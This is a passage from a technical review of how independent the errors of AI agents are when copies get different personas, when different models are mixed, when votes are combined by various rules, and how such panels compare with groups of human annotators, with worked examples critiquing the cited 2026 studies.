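Two robots that collect coloured objects and differ only in how they react to blue will behave identically where there are no blue objects. Balch therefore weighted each situation by how often the robots encountered it. Bettini and colleagues also used situations that arose during the task, because a policy may be undefined in situations that never came up in training. This approach makes sense for predicting everyday behaviour, but it gives little weight to rare decisions with serious consequences.

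Suppose a bank's two loan agents make the same choices on 98 of 100 applications and always make opposite choices on the other two. The average divergence is 0.02 bits, and the effective number of policies is 1.01. If those two applications account for 40% of the money at stake, weighting by money gives 0.4 bits and an effective number of 1.32. The bank could also search for the applications with the largest divergence. It would then need to retest the agents on these in fresh runs, because with hundreds of applications and only a few repeats of each, some will show large differences by chance.

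## Do persona prompts make copies of one model more independent?

Giving copies of one model different personas makes their writing noticeably different and can change their decisions. The few studies that measured errors directly suggest that the copies still make mostly the same mistakes.

### The resampling baseline

Copies of one model vary even when they all run the same prompt, so personas add independence only if they make the group vary more than this resampling baseline. The extra variation must also be in something that matters for the task, which for checking and voting is the agents' errors.

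Personas make the copies' mistakes more independent only if they make the copies good at different items. In an earlier example, a model had a success rate of 0.9 on 100 easy items and 0.3 on 100 hard ones, and the errors of two copies had a phi of 0.375. If a persona raises the second copy's rate to 0.9 on 20 of the hard items and lowers it to 0.3 on 20 of the easy ones, both agents are still right 60% of the time. Their success rates are now on the same side of the average for 160 items and on opposite sides for 40, so the covariance of the rates is 0.09 × (160 − 40)/200, or 0.054. Dividing by 0.24, as before, gives a phi of 0.225. If the persona changes only the wording, phi stays at 0.375.

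A persona can also make an agent more accurate without changing how its errors overlap with other agents' errors. The group's vote then improves, but a single agent given the same prompt would improve too. A fair test must therefore measure each persona's accuracy when it answers alone.

### Personas and K*

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares personas with the resampling baseline on the variety of the texts and the accuracy of the answers. It measures variety with K*, the Vendi score of order 1, computed from cosine similarities between embeddings of the agents' full reasoning.

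Their theory treats a group as having K "effective channels", or independent sources of evidence about the right answer. Each channel uncovers any missing piece of evidence with probability α, so K channels remove on average at least 1 − (1 − α)^K of the uncertainty. With α = 0.3, that is at least 30% for one channel, 51% for two and 83% for five. Computing K requires knowing the right answers, so Yang and colleagues use K* as a substitute. They don't prove that K* matches K, so only their experiments support the link between the two.

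The experiments used three open-weight models from 2023 and 2024, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Groups of 2 to 16 agents answered questions from seven benchmarks covering mathematics, logic, science, medicine, common sense and popular misconceptions. They either voted or debated for four rounds. Personas were short roles such as expert mathematician or careful logician. The table shows the voting results on the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), a set of school science questions. The single-model rows are averages over the three models.

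| Set-up | K* | Accuracy | K* of correct agents | K* of wrong agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1.20 | 81.3% | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| One model, different personas | 1.35 | 81.5% | 1.32 | 1.22 |
| Different models, one prompt | 1.25 | 83.8% | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| Different models and personas | 1.52 | 87.5% | 1.48 | 1.30 |

The first row is the resampling baseline. Personas raised K* more than three times as much as mixing models did, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, compared with 2.5 for the mix. In the debates, personas raised K* by the same amount, but accuracy fell from 81.6% to 81.0%. An organisation that used K* to choose between the second and third set-ups would pick the less accurate one. A likely reason is that a persona changes how a model explains its answers more than it changes which questions it can answer correctly.

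Results over all seven benchmarks were similar. The best voting accuracy at any group size was 65.5% for copies with one prompt and 66.0% for copies with personas.

### Larger gains in mixed groups

Another comparison by Yang and colleagues seems to contradict this. When the agents ran on a mix of the three models, adding personas raised average voting accuracy by 4.4 to 8.6 points, depending on group size.

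Part of the difference may come from majority voting. If personas correct two answers in a group of sixteen copies with twelve wrong and four right, the majority stays wrong. The same two corrections in a mixed group with nine wrong and seven right make the majority right. Mixed groups probably have more close votes, so a small improvement changes the result more often.

The personas may also have improved the agents individually. On multiple-choice questions in formal logic, two copies of OpenAI's gpt-5-mini scored 0% when they voted without personas and 36% with them. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the copies without personas probably failed to answer in the required form. The persona prompts probably happened to fix this, and more independence can't explain that kind of gain.

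The gain from personas also depended heavily on the model. Averaged over the five group sizes, personas improved the formal-logic votes by 7.8 points for copies of Qwen, 8.7 for copies of Llama and 0.8 for copies of Mistral. The mixed group gained 5.9 points, less than copies of Qwen or Llama alone, so mixing models didn't make personas more useful on this benchmark.

Finally, Yang and colleagues' averages are inconsistent. Two voting agents with different models and personas score 67.7% in one table and 72.5% in another, although both tables seem to describe the same set-up. The gap between half a point and several points may therefore come partly from how they calculated the averages.

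### Correct and incorrect reasoning

Yang and colleagues calculated K* separately for the agents that answered correctly and those that answered wrongly, to find out which kind of variety helps. On ARC, personas raised K* by 0.14 among correct agents and by 0.05 among wrong ones. Across their experiments, group size and set-up explained 6% of the differences in accuracy. Adding K* raised this to 21%, and adding the K* of correct agents instead raised it to 39%. The K* of wrong agents added almost nothing. Yang and colleagues conclude that groups do better when their members reach the right answer by different routes.

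However, the K* of correct agents partly measures how many agents were correct. Suppose sixteen agents write texts with a cosine similarity of 0.9 between every pair. The K* of the correct agents is 1.42 if four are right and 1.69 if twelve are right, although their reasoning is no more varied. It therefore tends to rise with accuracy, whatever makes the agents more accurate. Because the regression didn't control for the benchmark, this K* can also reflect how hard each benchmark is.

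Yang and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures variety in meaning rather than in information relevant to the task. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.39 using their main embedding model and 0.23 using another. They also leave open whether their results extend to larger models.

### Two agents out of three, or one?

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (2026) reports a much higher count for three copies of Qwen2.5-14B, prompted as a methodical solver, a sceptical verifier and a concise expert. Each copy wrote brief reasoning for 100 school mathematics problems. The embeddings of their reasoning had a mean cosine similarity of 0.888 and an "effective rank" of 2.17 out of 3, from which the paper concludes that the committee has the diversity of roughly two independent lines of reasoning.

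A Vendi score for three texts with that similarity would be about 1.4. The formulas differ only in that the effective rank uses the singular values of the embeddings instead of the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix. If the embeddings have equal length, the singular values are the square roots of those eigenvalues. For three equal similarities of 0.888, the eigenvalues are 2.776, 0.112 and 0.112, and the largest has a share of 93%. Their square roots are 1.666, 0.335 and 0.335, and the largest has a share of 71%. The more even shares have a higher entropy, which gives an effective rank of 2.22, close to the reported average.

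The difference grows with the size of the group. The next table assumes the same similarity between every pair.

| Formula | 3 agents | 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Kish formula, with similarity in place of correlation | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| Vendi score of order 1 | 1.37 | 1.73 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 2.22 | 6.01 |

Under the last formula, ten near-identical explanations would count as six. Different formulas share the name "effective number", so anyone comparing results across papers should check which formula each one used.

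The experiment also can't show what the roles contributed, because it didn't measure the effective rank of three copies with the same role. Three runs of the methodical solver might have scored 2.17 as well. The result was stable, though, at 2.21 in a second run and 2.09 with a different embedding model.

The paper also tests whether more distinct embeddings lead to better answers. It makes the three embeddings orthogonal, which gives an effective rank of exactly 3, and uses them to weight the agents' votes. Accuracy was 83% with the orthogonal embeddings and 87% with the original ones. Repeated runs of a single method differed by up to three points, so the drop may be largely noise, but there was no sign of improvement.

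### Persona sets designed to spread out

Even ordinary personas leave clear traces in what copies write. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a test on 145,090 posts and comments by simulated people, in which a program guessed which of 43 personas had written each text. The program was right 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance, and the effect appeared within every model tested.

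Moon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Homogeneity*, obtained much larger effects by designing the personas as a set. They started with 997 persona descriptions from an existing collection, which had a Vendi score of only 10.4. A language model rewrote the descriptions in response to written feedback, and the procedure kept the versions that lay far from the others in embedding space. From the enlarged pool, they selected the five personas whose closest pair was farthest apart. They did not use the test tasks to design or select the personas.

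The main test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a tin can. For each object, Gemma-4-31B answered five separate times without a persona, which is a proper resampling baseline, and once as each of the five personas. Moon and colleagues kept five uses from each answer. They measured diversity by how large a region the answers occupied in a simplified embedding space, and another language model rated how useful the ideas were.

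| Prompts | Diversity | Different categories per valid use | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 0.29 | 4.30 |
| Five random personas | 1.54 | 0.33 | 4.28 |
| Five evolved personas | 2.53 | 0.43 | 4.08 |

The evolved personas raised diversity by 78.8%, while random ones raised it by 8.7%, with overlapping confidence intervals. A set of 25 ideas fell into roughly seven categories without personas and eleven with the evolved ones. On open-ended questions, the Vendi score of 50 responses rose from 1.39 without personas to 2.17 with random personas and 2.81 with evolved ones. But random personas made almost no difference when the task was to name ten unrelated nouns.

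These are gains in the variety of ideas. The tasks had no right answers, so they couldn't show whether agents make the same mistakes, and the agents made no decisions. The results therefore don't show whether five loan agents with these personas would misjudge different applicants.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Hivemind*, let each copy invent its own persona. They collected 50 answers to each open question from models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Under the resampling baseline, the mean cosine similarity between answers was above 0.8 for every model. Invented personas lowered it, but not below 0.7. Adding extreme sampling temperatures lowered it to about 0.65. The persona descriptions differed from one another much more than the answers did.

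In this method, every copy receives the same instruction to invent a persona. The copies therefore still share one policy, though a more random one, so their effective number of policies is one. Assigning each copy a different, fixed persona can give them different policies.

### Errors under different personas

*Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) compares the error correlation between agents with the same persona to the correlation between agents with different personas, which is the comparison that matters most for checking and voting. In the paper's system, a model reads a medical case, creates five specialists suited to it and plays all five. The last two columns of the table apply the Kish formula to five agents.

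| Model | Correlation, same persona | Correlation, different personas | Effective number, same persona | Effective number, different personas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 | 1.33 | 1.39 |
| Gemma-4 26B | 0.667 | 0.644 | 1.36 | 1.40 |

The errors of different specialists were slightly more independent on both models, but this raised the effective number of agents by less than 0.1. Even an unlimited number of specialists would be equivalent to only about 1.5 independent agents.

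The full system nevertheless found more of the correct diagnoses than a single agent, by 4 to 12 percentage points on every model except the smallest. Its specialists also discuss the case, challenge one another and vote over seven rounds, so the gain can't be attributed to the personas alone. The task also suits a group with highly correlated errors, because each case has several correct diagnoses and one specialist who thinks of a missing one can get it added to the shared list.

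*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) found a similar result with a more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat. Three copies took the roles of sceptic, advocate and domain expert and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The phi coefficients for the three pairs of roles were 0.516, 0.645 and 0.858, with the highest between the advocate and the domain expert. The mean of 0.673 gives an effective number of 1.28 for the three agents. Ji pooled six benchmarks of differing difficulty, which raises phi. The study also had no comparison group of three identical prompts, so it shows that the roles shared most of their errors but not whether they shared fewer than plain copies would.

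Roles of this kind can also lower the error correlation without improving the verdict. Suppose all three agents rate the strength of the evidence identically, but the sceptic accepts claims rated at least 8 out of 10, the domain expert at least 6 and the advocate at least 4. The sceptic wrongly rejects some claims and the advocate wrongly accepts others, so their errors look more independent. But a claim gets at least two votes exactly when its rating is 6 or more, so the majority always agrees with the domain expert, and the panel is only as accurate as the domain expert alone.

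Ji also tried to improve the role prompts automatically. One rewrite of the sceptic's prompt raised accuracy by 5.8 points on 120 test items and by 5.0 points in a replication, though the first result was no longer significant after a correction for the seven alternatives tested. On 49 of the 120 items, the panel was wrong under every set of prompts. If seven sets of prompts had each missed half the items independently, all seven would have missed only about one item in common. Some of the 49 may simply be hard or wrongly labelled.

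### Decisions under different personas

Personas have a stronger effect on decisions that have no right answer. *THEATRON* (2026) tests agents that trade Apple and Tesla shares over many steps. It combines four models, two shares, three personas and three prompting methods, with five runs of each combination, for 360 trading histories in all. Because of the repeated runs, differences between personas can be compared with differences between runs of one persona. When the prompt included an example, the personas differed significantly in their actions and returns for every model and share.

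But different policies need not reflect different judgements, since an agent that buys whatever happens adds a policy to the group without assessing the evidence. With a persona meant to be overconfident and no example in the prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash kept buying Tesla shares, and all five runs produced the same 102 actions. Because the runs were identical, any difference from another persona looks large by comparison. Across the conditions the paper analysed, the separation in returns tended to be greatest where the agents' actions varied least.

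The effect of a persona may not carry over to another model either. *MatrAIx* (2026) gave personas to agents running on GPT-5.5 and on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, and ranked groups of personas by the outcomes they produced under each model. The rankings pointed in the same direction in 14 of 22 comparisons between two models, and the median rank correlation was 0.29. Only one characteristic, the persona's level of trust in a financial research tool, had a significant effect under all three models. Agents on GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reported the same age group as their persona about 16 to 17% of the time, which is no better than chance. An organisation that changes its underlying model would therefore need to measure the effect of its personas again.

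## How much independence does mixing different models add?

Different models share fewer mistakes than copies of one model, but panels of six to nine models have an effective number of only about two. In Yang and colleagues' test on school science questions, mixing models raised accuracy more than using personas did. The most accurate models tend to miss the same items even when they come from different companies, which limits the benefit of choosing models from different companies.

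### Shared wrong answers among 350 models

Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models, most of them through two public leaderboards that keep every model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, runs one, and Stanford University runs the other, Helm. The table shows how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
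|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance | 100% | 97.5% |

Some models from different companies were almost identical. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. An organisation that paired them for diversity would in effect be running two copies of one model.

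Kim and colleagues also estimated how much each shared feature adds to two models' agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had agreement about 13.5 points higher than two average models, compared with 5 points higher on Hugging Face.

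Part of this rise may come from the tests. Suppose 3% of the questions in a four-option test have a wrong answer key. Two models give the truly correct answer to all of these, so both are marked wrong for choosing the same option, and their errors on the other questions are independent. If each model misses 40% of the other questions, the two give the same answer on 44% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If each misses only 5%, that figure is 95%, because nearly all their shared errors come from the faulty key. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others and more accurate models may tend to choose them.

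### Twenty models as recruiters

In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of these 1,800 pairs by hand. They defined a model's error as the difference between its rating and the human one. For two models of average accuracy from different developers, these errors correlated at about 0.65. This probably overstates how much the models' mistakes overlap, because an error in a human rating shifts every model's measured error in the same direction. If the human ratings contained as much random error as each model's, two models whose own errors were independent would still show a correlation of 0.5.

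Kim and colleagues then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms use the same model, 75% of applicants get no interview. If all 20 rank applicants at random, 0.3% get none. When each firm used a model drawn at random from the set, about 20% got none. Between five and six firms ranking at random would leave out the same share, so by this measure the 20 firms gave applicants fewer than six independent chances. But even excellent recruiters would turn down some of the same applicants, so this figure reflects justified agreement as well as shared mistakes.

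In another simulation, 30 firms with one vacancy each competed for the 60 applicants. Among the markets in which firms used models, the firms hired the worst applicants when they all used the same model and the best when each used one of the developers' latest models. The latest models' ratings were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

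When all firms used one model, applicants who found a job were more likely to get one they wanted, because those the model rated highly received several offers. But sending more applications helped less: an applicant who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as one who applied to a single firm, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

### Nine judges from seven developers

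Kohli examined a smaller panel in more depth, with two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main task, which used 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as the right answer. Kohli also used 1,000 items from each of three other datasets.

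| Dataset | Task | Effective number | Majority vote | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | The same, with other texts | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | More plausible of two explanations | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | Better of two responses | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

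On MNLI, the mean phi over the 36 pairs of judges was 0.391. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

The vote was more accurate than the average judge, which was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, but hardly more accurate than the best one. An organisation that knew which judge was best could have saved the cost of the other eight, but it would need scored answers to identify the best judge.

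Panels of five judges had an average effective number of 1.96, and adding the other four judges raised it by only 0.22. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

### Does difficulty explain the gap?

The last column of the table estimates how accurate the same judges' majority vote would be if their errors were independent. Kohli sorted the items into three groups by how much the hundred people disagreed about them, then measured how often each judge gave each label for each correct label within each group. Kohli used these frequencies to simulate nine independent votes on every item, and repeated the simulation 10,000 times. On MNLI, the simulated majority was 22 percentage points more accurate than the real one.

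Kohli calculated that difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained only 6.8% of this gap with three groups and 13.5% with ten. Kohli attributes the rest to errors that the models share for other reasons.

The groups are too broad to support this conclusion. Suppose that every judge in a group has a 95% chance of being right on half the items and a 45% chance on the other half, and that the judges are independent given the item. Each judge is right on 70% of the items on average, and a simulation based only on that average predicts that a majority of nine will be right on 90%. The actual majority would be right on nearly all of the easier half but only 38% of the harder half, or 69% overall. This 21-point gap is almost the same as Kohli's, although the judges share nothing except which items they find hard.

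Human disagreement is also a weak guide to what the models find hard. Its rank correlation with disagreement among the judges was only 0.30. On items that people dispute, the correct label is itself uncertain. Of the 51 items that all nine judges missed, 36 came from the third of items with the most human disagreement, and on 22 no label had the support of half the people. On average, 35% of the people had given the panel's answer.

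Other results favour Kohli's explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67, so disputed labels can't be the main cause of the low count. The judges also shared a lean toward "contradiction". On 26 of the 51 items, the panel chose that label when the people had not, although it was the right label for only 16.5% of all items. Kohli also estimates that groups of people have about twice the effective number of the nine models. If correct, this suggests a cause specific to the models.

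The effective number of 2.18 is valid either way, but the 22-point gap isn't a good estimate of how much an organisation would gain by finding judges with different blind spots.

### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 legal questions with four options each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate, at 90.5%, and Cohere's Command R the least, at 57.7%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, lower than the best model, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the right answer, but that no unsupervised way of combining their votes recovers it.

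The 98.4% is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of four-option questions.

The 87% is also hard to interpret, because Manrique and colleagues give no chance rate. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it would be high even if errors were random. The expected share would be 100% when one model fails on a question, 67% when two fail and 63% when three fail. The 87% therefore isn't comparable to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found for pairs of models on Helm.

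A fairer baseline would account for how tempting each question's wrong options are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) builds one for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a given question are to match. A pair stands out only if its wrong answers match more often than estimated. The method helps find near-duplicates, but it hides mistakes that every model makes. Measuring difficulty by other models' success has the same problem.

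Voting also helped more than the comparison with the best model suggests. The 15 models averaged 74.6% accuracy, so the vote was almost ten points better than the average model, and only four models beat it. But if 15 models with 75% accuracy erred independently, at least eight would be right on 98% of the questions. The vote fell far short of that, so the models' errors must overlap considerably. Some of the overlap came from flaws in the test. Two of the ten hardest questions concerned a resolution whose text the models hadn't received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

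### Does the developer matter?

Manrique and colleagues grouped the models by how often they chose the same option, and found that the groups followed capability rather than developer. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But more accurate models agree more often even when their errors are independent. With independent errors, Claude Opus and Gemini would both be right on 79% of the questions, compared with 70% for the two Claude models.

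Measures that isolate the models' errors, or hold the true answer fixed, are more informative. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured phi among six frontier models (the most capable available) acting as judges on RewardBench. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) measured the "coupling" between ten judges on three yes-or-no tasks. A coupling of 0.4 means that one judge's yes multiplies the odds of another judge's yes by e^0.4, or about 1.5, if the true answer and all other votes stay the same. The table shows these results beside Kohli's for MNLI.

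| Task | Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences (MNLI) | Phi | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | Phi | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Does a passage answer a question? | Coupling | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Is a comment toxic? | Coupling | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Is a summary accurate? | Coupling | 0.10 to 0.32 | 0.11 |

Models from the same developer usually had more in common, but the difference was often small. Balasubramanian and colleagues state that models from the same developer are consistently more coupled than models from different developers, but on the summaries the two DeepSeek models were slightly less coupled than models from different developers. The same-developer figure for MNLI comes from only two pairs of models. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different developers, and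 the most correlated was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a phi of 0.60.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's scores on 62 tasks, while eight other models correlated with one another at about 0.90. But the scores measure how far each model's answers deviated, and Claude and Gemini deviated least. When two models deviate little, much of the variation in their scores may be noise, so a low correlation is weak evidence that their errors are independent.

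*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) compares different models with copies directly. In it, 15 small models gave rough estimates of various quantities. The errors of two answers had a correlation of 0.906 when they came from the same model and 0.591 when they came from different models. By the Kish formula, 30 answers from one model count as 1.10 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models count as 1.65. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than others. An organisation running 30 copies would gain by switching to several models, but on this evidence they needn't come from different families.

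### Mixing strong and weak models

Differences in capability seem to add more independence than differences in developer. The six frontier judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* averaged 89% accuracy on the RewardBench items, with a mean phi of 0.44 and an effective number of 1.88. The mean phi between a frontier judge and an open-weight one was 0.07. A pair with one of each has an effective number of 1.87, almost the same as all six frontier judges. Unequal accuracy limits how high phi can be, but that limit is probably far above 0.07, so it can't explain a value this low.

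Mixing different models can add independence and make a vote less accurate. For example, if one judge is right on 89% of items and two weaker ones on 65% each, with fully independent errors, their majority vote is right on only 83%, because the weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. The paper also found that the panel with the most independent evidence didn't always have the most accurate vote.

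The study with the most recent models, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), covers 67 models from 21 families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. In a pool of 15 frontier models, all 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, or 3.3%. A bell-curve model based on their average correlation predicted far fewer such questions. The discrepancy remained with only one model per developer in the pool, so it doesn't come from several models by one company failing together.

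### Can a better voting rule recover the loss?

A voting rule that accounts for the overlap can sometimes be much more accurate than a plain vote. Suppose nine agents are five copies of one model and one copy each of four others. Each model is right on 80% of items, copies always agree, and different models err independently. The five copies always form a majority, so a plain vote is right 80% of the time. Giving each model one vote raises this to 94%.

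Kohli tried three rules for combining the nine judges' votes. The first, the Dawid-Skene method (1979), estimates each judge's error rates from the votes alone and weights the votes accordingly. The second weighted votes by each judge's measured accuracy. These two closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. The third chose weights from the correlations between the judges' errors. It raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Kohli concludes that the correlated votes are the problem, and that the rule for combining them makes little difference.

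Balasubramanian and colleagues reached a more optimistic result using an Ising model. The model gives each judge its own tendency to say yes and each pair of judges a coupling, which sets how strongly their votes are linked. One variant keeps the couplings the same whatever the true answer is, and the other lets them differ depending on whether the true answer is yes or no. The method estimates the tendencies and couplings from the judges' votes on many items, without knowing the right answers. The table shows the accuracy of each rule with all ten judges.

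| Rule | Does a passage answer a question? | Is a comment toxic? | Is a summary accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.4% | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Weighted vote that assumes independence | 82.0% | 69.4% | 73.7% |
| Ising model, same couplings | 89.9% | 78.0% | 80.6% |
| Ising model, different couplings | 91.2% | 79.2% | 80.1% |

Balasubramanian and colleagues explain how the pattern of agreement among agents can carry information that individual votes lack. Suppose a thousand agents check documents for forgery. On genuine documents, each agent independently raises a false alarm 20% of the time. Forgeries affect all the agents together: 70% of the time, 90% of agents flag the document, and 30% of the time, the forgery is good enough that only 2% do. A majority vote misses these good forgeries. But a genuine document almost always gets about 200 flags, so one with only 20 is suspicious.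 A rule that also rejects documents with fewer than 100 flags catches nearly every forgery. They prove that in settings like this, a rule that treats the agents as independent keeps failing on a fixed share of items however many agents there are, while the error of the best rule falls to zero as agents are added.

The proof concerns very large groups. If nine agents check the documents and one document in twenty is a forgery, a document with no flags has only a 9% chance of being forged, so the best decision is still to accept it.

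The results differ partly because the panels differ. Balasubramanian and colleagues had ten judges from only four developers, including three Claude models and three Llama models, so a rule could give less weight to judges that tend to vote together. Kohli's nine judges came from seven developers, and removing any one of them changed the effective number by at most 0.13. When all the judges overlap to a similar degree, counting some votes less helps little. When the judges are interchangeable copies, the only information in their yes-or-no votes is the number of yeses, so a better rule can only change which totals count as a yes.

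The Ising model also needs a lot of data. For ten judges, the version with different couplings has 111 parameters to estimate, compared with 21 for the weighted vote that assumes independence. Balasubramanian and colleagues used up to 3,000 items per task. On the summaries, where they had only 1,000, the simpler Ising model did just as well. The estimates depend on the judges still agreeing and disagreeing in the same ways, so an organisation would have to redo them when the cases or the models change.

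Neither result shows how much a better rule could recover in general. Kohli's rules all give each judge a separate weight, so their failure doesn't show that a rule using pairs of votes would also fail. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare their rules with other ways of combining votes but not with the best single judge, which was Kohli's main point of comparison. Any rule that accepts unanimous verdicts will get 29 MNLI items wrong, because all nine judges gave the same wrong label on them.

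An organisation can also have a judge pick the best answer instead of putting the answers to a vote. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared the two methods on 42 open-ended tasks. The answer that a panel of model judges picked from a mixed team beat a single model's answer 81% of the time. The figure was 51% when the panel picked from copies of Claude Opus, and 50% when the mixed team used a majority vote. The measured advantage shrank considerably when judges that had not helped pick the answers did the scoring.

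Selection can fail when the judge shares the agents' mistakes. Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models' answers and found that a judge accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer.

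## How do groups of AI agents compare with groups of people?

In existing comparisons, groups of people usually show more independence and variety than groups of AI agents. The size of the difference is uncertain because it depends on how researchers formed the human groups and decided which answers were right. People's judgements also overlap, so a group of people isn't a benchmark of full independence.

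### Ten people and nine models

Kohli applied the Kish formula to both people and the nine model judges on the three datasets with 100 human labels per item. The human correlations in the table follow from the effective numbers for people.

| Dataset | Nine models | Ten people | Correlation between models | Correlation between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 5.79 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 4.78 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
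| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 4.03 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

Nine people would count as about 5.5 independent people on MNLI, 4.6 on SNLI and 3.9 on AlphaNLI, which is 1.6 to 2.5 times the effective number of the models. But the people are still far from independent. With these correlations, an unlimited number of people would count as at most 12 on MNLI, 8 on SNLI and 6 on AlphaNLI.

Kohli simulated ten people by drawing ten labels at random for each item from the pool of 100, treating the annotators as interchangeable. Each simulated person's labels therefore come from a mix of annotators. By construction, the labels are independent given the item, like separate runs of one model, and they correlate only because people agree more on some items than on others. This is a reasonable model of ten strangers from the same pool, but it could miss habits shared by ten colleagues who learned the task from one manual.

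Careless mistakes can also raise the effective number, because random slips lower phi just as lucky guesses do. If ten of the copies in the earlier example with easy and hard items guessed between two options on a fifth of the items, their accuracy would fall but their effective number would rise from 2.3 to 3.2. Human annotators presumably make such slips, while the models ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, so inattention may explain some of the people's extra independence.

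### Scoring people against their own majority

Kohli counted a label as right if it was the most common of the 100 labels for that item, and the simulated people's labels came from the same 100. This scoring can make the simulated people look more independent than they are, because a mistake that most people make counts as right.

Suppose ten people answer 100 questions with two options each. On 80 questions, each person has a 90% chance of being right. On the other 20, a common misconception gives each person a 90% chance of being wrong.

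| | Scored against the truth | Scored against the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each person | 74% | 90% |
| Phi | 0.53 | 0 |
| Effective number of ten people | 1.7 | 10 |

The same scoring can make models look less independent. If nine models all avoided the misconception, they would all be marked wrong on the same 20 items, which would raise their error correlation.

Even without a misconception, using the majority's answer as the correct label limits how strongly people's errors can correlate. With two options, at least half the people are right on every item, so if they are right 80% of the time on average, phi can't exceed 0.375. The models have no such limit, because they can all fail on the same items.

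For the tasks in these datasets, the majority label is a defensible standard, since a sentence arguably implies whatever most readers take it to imply. But the effective numbers then describe departures from the human consensus, which people can't all make at once. Using half of the labels to set the right answers and the other half to represent people wouldn't solve this, because both halves would share any misconception. Kohli concludes that the low count is specific to language models. It is plausible that people are more independent than the models, but the scoring, the simulated groups and careless mistakes all tend to make people look more independent than they are, so a factor of two is probably too high.

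### How many people is a panel of models worth?

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, use a method that doesn't require a single right answer for each item. They gave 32 models 1,000 items from each of the same three datasets and compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of people choosing it. They then calculated how many randomly drawn human labels per item would match the human shares as closely as the models did.

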